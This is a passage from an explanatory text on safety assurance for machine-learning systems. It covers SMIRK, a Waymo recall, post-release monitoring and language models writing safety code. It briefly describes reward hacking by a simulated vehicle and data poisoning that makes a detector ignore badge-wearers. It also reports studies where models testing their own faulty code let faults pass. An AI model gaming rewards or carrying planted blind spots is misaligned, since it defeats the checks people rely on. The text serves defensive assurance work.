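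The program may also earn a high reward by doing something its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse. A high reward is therefore poor evidence of safety, so the verifiers have to measure collisions and other dangers directly. The error log must also record sequences of actions, since one action may look harmless by itself.

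Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in danger zones.

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
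| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the researchers advise going back to the data stage. The passing results are also weaker than they look. A vehicle that really succeeded in only 58% of missions could score 60.2% in 1,000 trials. The requirement sets a maximum of 20 time steps in danger zones, and a vehicle that averages 16 could still spend 40 there in some missions.

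### SMIRK, a complete public case

Companies seldom publish their assurance cases, but Borg and colleagues have released the full safety case for SMIRK, along with its code and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that a Swedish research project built to demonstrate AMLAS. It runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

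SMIRK's radar detects an object. If the car would hit it within four seconds, a trained detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second trained model, the anomaly detector, then rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake hard for a traffic cone. The project took needless braking seriously because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

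The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

The main requirements and the results on the final verification images were as follows.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
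|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

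The project then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK still met its top-level requirement to start braking when a collision was imminent. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects. It also passed when the project repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes.

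Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The only objects the detector could mistake for pedestrians were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, because the simulator contains only what somebody adds to it. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The detector performed noticeably worse on pedestrians at the edge of the image. The 93% target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, although the project checked that it worked for SMIRK. None of the requirements limits the rate of dangerous failures, so the case could not support a claim to a safety integrity level (SIL).

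### Checking SMIRK's figures

Because the project published so much, outsiders can check its conclusions, and some simple arithmetic turns up three problems.

The first is in the last row of the table. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, the figure was 2.3%, so SMIRK met the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the limits may be a misprint.

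The second problem is that the 25 test scenarios do not include every pair of feature values, although Borg and colleagues state that they do. The scenarios varied six features, including six types of pedestrian and five directions of movement. Those two features alone have 30 combinations, and each scenario can cover only one of them. For instance, no scenario has the child walking straight towards the car.

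The third matters most for safety. Borg and colleagues identify children as the group with the weakest results, mainly because the detector misses them at long range. But within the operating domain, the male road worker fared much worse. He accounts for more than 90% of the extra misses that the anomaly detector caused. If the three figures in the verification images appeared about equally often within 50 metres, as the scripts suggest, the system missed him in about 9% of the images that showed him at that range. The limit was 7%, which SMIRK met only on average.

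A likely explanation is that the training images showed people in casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector treated work clothes as unfamiliar. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so later images cannot correct the mistake. SMIRK did brake for the road worker in all eight system tests that included him, but a system that ignored him in 9% of encounters would still pass all eight nearly half the time. A detector trained on similar images could also reject people in a warehouse where everyone wears high-visibility vests.

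The SMIRK team followed the method carefully, and these mistakes don't make SMIRK a bad project. A company that kept its data private could have made the same mistakes without outsiders finding them.

### Fuller cases since 2022

Later examples have gone further than SMIRK in some respects, but the ones described here are less complete. Hawkins's 2025 stop-sign example builds the argument in stages from the vehicle's requirements to independent verification, but it is illustrative and does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. Imrie and colleagues mention a 2024 safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on a physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar. It uses only three of the six AMLAS stages, and these were applied after the component was built.

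Fear of liability may be one reason why fuller cases are rare. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project had to obscure who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

Critics object that writing an assurance case encourages people to look for evidence that the product is safe and to overlook evidence that it is not. The standard example is a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before.

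*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into a fire on a Nimrod aircraft, concluded that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. They left many hazards unresolved. The company hired as independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports.

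The same mistake is easy to make with machine learning. After a year without an accident, the truck's developers may regard the case as a formality, even though the earlier calculation showed that a year of clean operation with ten trucks leaves the true miss rate very uncertain. A busy reviewer faced with 34 documents may also check only that each one exists, not whether it is right.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod failure came from how people used the safety case. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand rather than abolishing them, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Defenders also ask what would replace safety cases. Chen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars based on a single large model cannot rely on compliance with standards alone, because too few validated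 standards exist for the technology.

The second reply is persuasive for machine learning, because a developer with no accepted checklist still has to explain why the evidence is enough. But even on the first reply's account, the method works only if its users are willing to find problems. A manager should therefore ask which hazards the case revealed and what the developers changed as a result. If it revealed none, the case was probably written to justify a decision the company had already made.

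### Assurance 2.0: recording doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is meant to reduce this bias by making doubts part of the case. According to Chen and colleagues, it supplements the usual claims, arguments and evidence with side claims, which justify steps in the reasoning, and defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, an argument or some evidence might be wrong. The developers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk.

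In the truck's fragment, the developers multiplied two miss rates. Under Assurance 2.0, they would have to justify this with a side claim that the camera is no more likely to miss people the scanner misses than anyone else. A reviewer could enter a defeater, for example that dark overalls are hard for both sensors to detect. The developers might respond by testing the camera on people the scanner cannot detect. If the camera missed nobody in a large enough trial, they could mark the defeater as answered and link it to the results. If it missed several people, they would have to withdraw the claim or change the truck.

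Developers are meant to keep looking for defeaters until they judge that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Nobody can prove that the search is complete, and a team that wants to finish may write only defeaters it can easily answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining weaknesses. Two sensible precautions are to have people outside the project write some of the defeaters and to keep the answered ones in the case so that an assessor can judge the answers.

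### Independent assessment

In a functional safety assessment under IEC 61508, assessors use evidence to judge whether the safety-related system achieves functional safety. This goes beyond verifying each stage of the work. The 2010 edition names three levels of independence for the assessors. An independent person took no part in the work and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has its own management and resources.

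For the design and construction of the system, the minimum level depends on the SIL.

| SIL | Minimum independence | If the project is unusually new or complex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person |
| 2 | Person | Department |
| 3 | Department | Organisation |
| 4 | Organisation | Organisation |

A team's lack of experience with similar designs also counts towards the stricter level of independence. If the truck's stopping function needs SIL 2, a trained detector is new enough that the developers should plan for at least an independent department. For other phases, such as hazard analysis and installation, the level depends on how serious an accident could be. According to IEC, the third edition adds an annex of requirements on levels of independence and more detailed requirements on competence.

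Competence matters because a fully independent assessor can still miss a problem. An expert in relays, for example, may not think to ask whether the same worker appears in both the training and the test images. Commercial interests can also weaken independence, since an outside company that hopes for more work from the manufacturer may be less willing to object than a senior engineer in another department.

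SMIRK shows how hard it is to combine technical expertise with independence. The engineers who led the verification took no part in developing the model, which a different company had led. However, both companies belonged to the same project, and people from both co-wrote the paper. Reviewers from the participating organisations also inspected the requirements and data specifications. They were well qualified to find technical errors, but they all had some interest in the project's success.

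The truck's assessors should therefore work from the original records as well as the finished case. They could recalculate the miss rate for each group of people, choose some test scenarios themselves and compare the limits in the requirements with those in the results. Checks like these revealed the problems in SMIRK, and they take a few days at most. If the developers refuse access to the data, the assessors should say so in their report. The manager who has to sign off the truck should read that part first.

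### What a certificate covers

A certificate records an assessor's conclusion about a particular item, and a buyer can rarely tell from the product's name what the assessor examined. In December 2021, for example, Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved an automated lane-keeping system from Mercedes-Benz under a United Nations regulation. The approval allowed the car to drive itself on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver ready to take over. It covered the driving function of that type of vehicle but did not give a SIL to any trained model inside the car, so another manufacturer could not claim the same approval by buying the same camera software.

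Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse a "certified" person detector. The certificate might cover the supplier's development process, which would not establish how often this detector misses people. It might cover the detector as a component, provided that the buyer adds a laser scanner and keeps the aisles above 100 lux. The buyer would have to show that the warehouse meets those conditions. Only a certificate for the complete stopping function would cover the camera, scanner, controller and brakes together, and it would apply only within the stated operating domain.

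The manager should ask for the assessment report behind the certificate, because the report lists the conditions and any unresolved doubts. The manager should also check what the certifier is accredited to assess. National accreditation bodies confirm that certifiers are competent only for listed kinds of work, so a certifier accredited for conventional electronics may not be accredited for trained models. The report should also identify the exact version of the model. If it covers version 3 and the supplier delivers version 4, the certificate does not apply until somebody has assessed the change.

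## What has to continue after release?

An assessor approves one version of the truck for one operating domain, and neither is likely to stay the same for long. The developers' assurance case covers version 3 of the detector in this warehouse. If the warehouse buys new uniforms, the evidence no longer covers the people working around the truck, even though the model hasn't changed. If the developers then retrain the model to recognise the uniforms, they also need new evidence for the retrained model. The IET considers it critical that companies use an AI system only in environments where it has been validated, so the company has to watch for both kinds of change for as long as the truck is in use.

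### When the warehouse changes

Suppose the warehouse issues dark green jackets, repaints its floor with a glossy coating and replaces a damaged camera on one truck. Each change can cause distribution shift. The jackets may blend into the racks, the floor may reflect lamps and people, and the new camera may record dark colours as almost black. Simple checks on the operating domain don't detect these problems, because the aisles are still brighter than 100 lux and the camera has the specified resolution.

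The developers can look for these changes by comparing statistics of the camera images with those of the test images, counting disagreements between the camera and the laser scanner, and asking staff to report near misses.

| Change | Image statistics | Disagreements between sensors | Near-miss reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green jackets | Hardly move | The scanner stops for more people the camera missed | Staff notice late stops |
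| Glossy floor | Jump on every truck at once | The camera reports people where the scanner finds nothing | Staff complain about needless stops |
| New camera | Jump on one truck after the repair | Rise on one truck | Probably too few to notice at first |

Image statistics need no labels and respond quickly, but they can miss the most dangerous changes. If a worker fills 3% of the image and changes from a jacket with a brightness of 150 to one with a brightness of 40, the image's average brightness falls by only 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most images contain no people, so the daily average would barely change.

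Disagreements between the scanner and the camera are more useful than average brightness because somebody can review the encounters behind them. If the scanner stops the truck for a person the camera did not report, the camera's detector has made a mistake. Counting disagreements still leaves out people whom both sensors miss. Those people may report the incident themselves, but people report unevenly. Reports could fall from ten a month to two because a manager disciplined someone for walking in the aisle, without the truck becoming any safer.

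### Choosing an alarm threshold

Suppose the warehouse has ten trucks, which together meet about 1,500 people a week. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 would miss about eight people a year. If the jackets doubled that rate, the developers might need months to notice. They could instead count late detections, in which the detector finds the person with less than 0.3 seconds to spare. These are more common than misses and are likely to increase for the same reasons.

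In normal use, the fleet has four late detections a week on average. The number varies by chance, so an alarm set at five would go off in more than a third of ordinary weeks. The table shows how often alarms at higher thresholds would go off, calculated with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events.

| Late detections in a week that trigger the alarm | False alarms a year | Average wait to detect a doubling |
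|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.5 weeks |
| 12 | 0.05 | 8.9 weeks |

After each alarm, the warehouse might halve the trucks' speed for two days while an engineer reviews the recordings, losing about ten truck-days of work. With a threshold of eight, about 27 truck-days a year would be lost to false alarms, compared with about four at a threshold of ten. But the lower threshold would detect a doubling 1.7 weeks sooner, so people would have about 2,600 fewer encounters with a weakened detector. A threshold of ten may be reasonable if the scanner also protects people, but eight is easier to defend if the camera is their only protection.

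The more counts developers watch, the more false alarms they get. With 20 separate counts like this one, each with a threshold of eight, they would get about one false alarm a week, and the engineers might soon stop investigating alarms carefully.

### When the model changes

Suppose an alarm leads the developers to retrain the detector with 2,000 images of people in green jackets. Before they release version 4, they carry out an impact analysis to identify everything the change could affect. They mark each claim in the assurance case that relies on version 3. These include claims about the miss rate for every posture and light level, the camera's ability to find people the scanner misses, the settings of the runtime monitor and the time the model takes to process an image. The tests of the brake controller remain valid if the new model reports people in the same format and just as quickly.

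The analysis depends on an exact record of what changed. The IET recommends configuration control for hardware, software, data, algorithm development, operating systems and third-party code. "Version 4" should therefore identify one tested combination of these. If a technician installs the new model but leaves the old detection threshold in place, the truck is running a combination that nobody has tested.

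Retraining can make the detector miss people it used to find, because the training algorithm is designed to reduce the total error over all the images. A large improvement in the scores of people in green jackets can outweigh a small drop in the scores of people carrying boxes. Someone with a box who scored 0.52 under version 3 might score 0.48 under version 4, just below the threshold of 0.5.

A lower total can hide new misses. Suppose version 3 missed 40 people in 10,000 recorded encounters and version 4 misses 25. Version 4 might have found 30 of those 40 but missed 15 people that version 3 found. If all 15 were carrying boxes, the developers have replaced one dangerous weakness with another, a failure to detect people carrying boxes.

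Regression tests repeat earlier tests on the new version to find cases that it handles worse than the old one. The developers should compare the two versions on each encounter and apply a separate limit to each group of people. They should also add every past failure to the tests, with variations, because a model that detects a crouching worker in one recording may miss a crouching worker in another.

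In a staged release, the developers install version 4 on a few trucks first. One truck would meet about 300 people in two weeks. If it missed none of them, the developers could conclude, by the rule of three, only that version 4 misses no more than about one person in 100. This trial could reveal a gross error but not a modest loss of performance. The developers would learn more by running version 4 in the background on every truck while version 3 stays in control, and reviewing the encounters in which the two disagree.

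They also need to be able to roll back to the earlier version. This is a good remedy for a bad update, and they should rehearse it. But version 3 still has trouble with green jackets, so after a rollback the warehouse would have to slow the trucks down or change the jackets until the developers have a better model.

### Agreeing changes in advance

If an outside body has to approve every new model, developers may put off safety improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers avoid some of this delay through predetermined change control plans. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

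A manufacturer submits its plan with the application to market the device. The plan describes the intended changes and includes a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model. The protocol also sets the results each new version must achieve. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol.

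The device must keep its intended use. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, but the manufacturer could not use the plan to make the software look for tumours as well. A version that fails the agreed tests also falls outside the plan.

The truck's developers could agree on a similar plan with their assessor. It might exclude a higher speed but allow retraining for new clothing, provided the new version meets the limit for every group of people. The assessor could then check later versions against the plan instead of starting again. The agreement would not have the legal force of an FDA authorisation, and IEC 61508 would still require an impact analysis for each modification.

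Testing is a bigger obstacle. The maker of the stroke software can run each new version on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses. The truck's developers, using ten trucks, would need nearly five months to collect enough encounters, even for a limit of one in 10,000. If they kept replaying the same recordings, the recordings would gradually become development data, so a credible plan would have to include fresh encounters for each version.

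Other sectors have adopted parts of the idea. Under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and the first assessment covered. United Nations Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to check whether each software update affects a vehicle's approval, but it does not provide for approving changes in advance.

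### Security throughout the product's life

The assurance case depends on the trucks running the model the developers tested. If an attacker replaces that model, the test results no longer apply. The failure rates don't apply either, because an attacker can disable the detector and its monitor on all ten trucks at once, at the worst moment. A serious intrusion therefore voids the safety argument even if nobody has found any damage. The warehouse should stop relying on the detector until the developers have shown that the trucks still run the approved version.

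An attacker may tamper with the training data, for example by adding 200 images of people wearing a particular yellow badge and leaving those people unlabelled. The detector may then learn to ignore anyone wearing the badge and still pass every test, because nobody in the test images wears one. The risk continues after release if the developers retrain the detector with images from trucks in use. They should record who added and labelled each image, and keep the test data under separate control.

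Someone with access to the finished model could make the truck miss many more people without retraining it, by raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 in a settings file. To prevent this, the developers can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a secret key. The truck checks the signature before it loads the model or its settings. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the model is safe, because developers who trained it on the images with the yellow badge would still sign the corrupted model.

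An attacker could reach the whole fleet through the update system. Someone who steals the signing key can send a false update that every truck accepts. Even without the key, an attacker might send an old, correctly signed version with a known weakness. Trucks should therefore reject older versions, but the developers also need a way to roll back, so they might require two authorised people to approve any rollback. Staged release also helps, because a bad update reaches one truck before it reaches the other nine.

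A security flaw in the truck's operating system may need a patch within days, but the patch could slow the computer and use up some of the one-second margin for detecting a person. The developers should agree in advance on a short set of timing and stopping tests for such patches, and on how the trucks will operate if even those tests take too long.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable. Such action is almost certainly foreseeable for a truck that receives updates over a network.

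### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It voluntarily publishes how far they drive, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
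|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Its figures for human drivers come from police records in the same cities, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still be calculated to have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

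An independent study covering fewer miles reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), published by a research institute that American insurers fund, reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In the study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read a description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and consider the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

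*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passengers to injure. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports another objection, that the human benchmark includes old cars without modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking. Both objections could reduce Waymo's advantage. They do less to explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, though better brakes may account for some of it.

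Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software versions, so they are good evidence about how Waymo has managed its fleet but much weaker evidence about its next version.

Waymo's record is also too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. It is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 would be needed, but their figure assumed no deaths. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. He gives the average American rate as about one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the same distance. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

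### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software had long included a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and make the car move off. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so an impact analysis limited to the changed part could easily have missed the problem.

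Waymo found the first known case through monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December, the company issued a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed the problem.

The citations cover about seven weeks. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drives about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so a driver who made this mistake at the same rate might never get a citation. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident, and judged from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably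 already happened.

The fix did not end the violations. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The car drove past the extended stop arms after the assistant answered "No", an error that better prediction software would not have corrected.

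On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and pursued, and the period includes the summer holidays.

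Waymo has also responded to problems by narrowing its operating domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of such floods while it worked on a permanent remedy. Closing an aisle would narrow the truck's operating domain in the same way, within minutes of an alarm.

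Deciding when to lift such a restriction is harder. Waymo limited freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that freeway trips resumed in July. On 11 November, California barred the driverless cars from its freeways after three of them entered another construction closure, and Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. Waymo's crash comparison could not have shown whether the cars were ready to return, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's regulator will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions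 work.

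## Can AI tools be used to build safety systems?

Suppose a competitor's truck contains no trained model. It uses a laser scanner to detect people and a conventional program to apply the brakes. AI can still affect whether the truck stops, because its developers may have used a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to write the code, requirements, tests or hazard analysis. Reviewers can at least read what the model wrote, but they still have to find its mistakes before the truck leaves the factory.

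### Usage levels B1 and B2

In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, AI used only in development is at level B1 if the finished function can make automated decisions and at level B2 if it cannot. The same language model is therefore at level B1 when it writes part of the brake controller and at level B2 when it writes the brake temperature display, so a company cannot classify its coding assistant once for all projects.

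The technology class is harder to settle. Nobody could develop and review a large language model under existing safety standards, so an assessor who looked only at the model might put it in class III, for which TR 5469 gives no adequate methods even at level B2. The developers have a better case for class II if they rely on checking the model's code rather than on trusting the model, because the code has a specification and conventional reviews and tests work on it.

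### Tool classes and qualification

Safety engineers worried about tools long before language models existed, because a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. The European railway software standard EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, sorts tools into three classes by how their errors could reach the product. IEC 61508 uses the same three labels. Each class in the table must also meet the requirements of the class listed above it.

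| Class | What an error in the tool can do | AI example for the truck | Demands if the function has a SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code or its data | An assistant that tidies meeting notes | Choose a tool that suits the job |
| T2 | Hide a fault, but not create one | A model that writes tests | Identify the tool's possible failures and the measures against them, have a manual that defines its behaviour, and justify every version |
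| T3 | Put a fault into the product | A model that writes the brake controller | Show that the output meets its specification or that checks detect the failures |

The standard gives a requirements tool that cannot generate code as an example of T1. That class suits a database that stores requirements, but not a language model that drafts them, because T1 excludes tools whose output contributes to the code even indirectly. The model might change a limit of 50 milliseconds to 500. The programmer would then build the wrong controller, and the tester, working from the same requirement, would pass it. A supplier that puts all its AI tools in T1 avoids having to provide nearly all the evidence that the higher classes require.

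Qualification is the work of justifying trust in a tool. For a T3 tool, EN 50716 accepts several kinds of evidence, including a documented history of successful use, validation of the tool, comparison with a different tool and verification of the output. A long history is good evidence for a compiler that many projects have used unchanged. It is weaker evidence for a language model, because each request is new and the supplier may replace the model at any time. If validation tested the model on 300 representative programming tasks and found no mistakes, the rule of three would show only that the model fails in at most 1% of such tasks. A controller built from 200 pieces of the model's code could still contain two faulty pieces on average.

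That leaves verifying the output as the most practical choice. When a tool replaces manual work, EN 50716 lets developers justify the result through the same steps they would apply to a person's work. The truck's developers could therefore treat the model's code as if a new programmer had written it. Much of the time saved in writing then goes into checking. If the model produces 2,000 lines in a few minutes and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, the review takes ten hours. If a manager schedules only two, most of the code will not be read properly.

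### Faults in AI-written code

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) classified the causes of errors in 86,726 pieces of code that seven language models had written in four programming languages. All of the code had failed to compile or failed while running. It often lacked basic checks on its inputs or its use of memory. If the truck's scanner failed and sent 65,535 millimetres, the largest number it can express, code without an input check would treat this as 65 metres of clear aisle. The study covered only faulty code, so it cannot show how often the models make such mistakes.

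An earlier study used a formal verification tool to check 112,000 programs written by seven older AI models. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with that tool, most of the C programs had at least one violation that the tool could prove. The newest models may well do better, but the study is a good example of checking AI-written code with a tool that works on different principles from the models.

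Asking the assistant to check its own work is less dependable. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tested five assistants against MISRA C++, a set of coding rules common in safety-related software. For one rule, ChatGPT fixed all 8 of its violations, DeepSeek fixed none of its 5, and Meta AI fixed 4 of its 21. For another rule, DeepSeek fixed all 6 of its violations. A conventional rule checker would be better for this job because it applies the same test to every line.

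Supporters of these tools reply that human programmers make mistakes too, and that safety standards already assume so. This is a fair point, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. If reviews and tests catch a fault, it does not matter whether a person or a tool wrote it. But the argument holds only if those reviews and tests stay as strong as before, and companies are tempted to hand them to the same model that wrote the code.

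### One model for the code and the tests

Suppose a language model writes the truck's speed limiter and omits the distance the truck covers before the brakes engage. The code then allows 2 metres per second with only 2 metres clear, although the truck needs 3 metres to stop. If the developers ask the same model to test this code, it may derive the expected answers from the code and so take 2 metres as correct. The tests would all pass and run every line of code, but the truck would hit a person 2 metres away at about 1.4 metres per second. A tester who worked from the requirement would expect 3 metres and find the fault.

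In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) measured this effect across a range of programming tasks. When a model wrote tests after faulty code, fault detection was only 14%, significantly lower than when it wrote the tests independently. Faults in the code reappeared in the tests as expected behaviour.

Better instructions only slightly improve the tests that language models write. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined code from five language models and the tests that models wrote for it. Even when the models were given inputs known to trigger the faults and a plain description of what the code should do, their tests detected at most about 30% of faults. A test needs a correct expected result as well as an input, and the models often got the expected result wrong. At that rate, testing would miss about seven of every ten such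 faults in the brake controller. The figure is a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict the result for any particular project, because the faults came from language models and may not represent those in real products.

Coverage does not reveal the problem either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage could be a moderate guide to how many faults a set of tests would find, but only when the model wrote the tests from correct code. The relationship was weak when the model wrote them from faulty code, and developers usually do not know whether their code is faulty.

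Using a second model to check the first may not give much independence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study in which one AI agent wrote chip designs and another revised them. The second accepted errors from the first because both had the same training background. The paper also cites evidence that mistakes by AI checkers cluster more than human mistakes do. Such shared errors are another form of common-cause failure. The simplest precaution is for a person to write down the expected results, based on the requirement, before any person or model writes the code.

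### AI-assisted hazard analysis

A missed hazard is worse than a coding fault in one respect, because later tests check the product against requirements that don't cover it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with certified engineers at identifying and rating hazards. The study collected 3,000 cases from real car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not, and tested the models on 1,000 of them. Each case gives the road, weather, speeds and other traffic. The models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate how often the situation occurs (exposure), how bad the injuries could be (severity) and whether people could avoid the harm (controllability). A table in ISO 26262 converts those three ratings into either an ASIL or a decision that ordinary quality management is enough.

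The models usually identified the people at risk but were much worse at the ratings. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings from 0 to 1 with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false ones and gives rare ratings the same weight as common ones. For comparison, they wrote a few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The last column shows how many of the 18 results, from nine models each tested with two kinds of instructions, were worse than the rules.

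| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Results worse than the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The most dangerous mistake is to decide that a hazard needs no ASIL when it does, because a team that accepts that answer will drop the special safety requirements for the hazard. The models made this mistake in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. The written reasoning might also have made the wrong answers more convincing to a busy reviewer.

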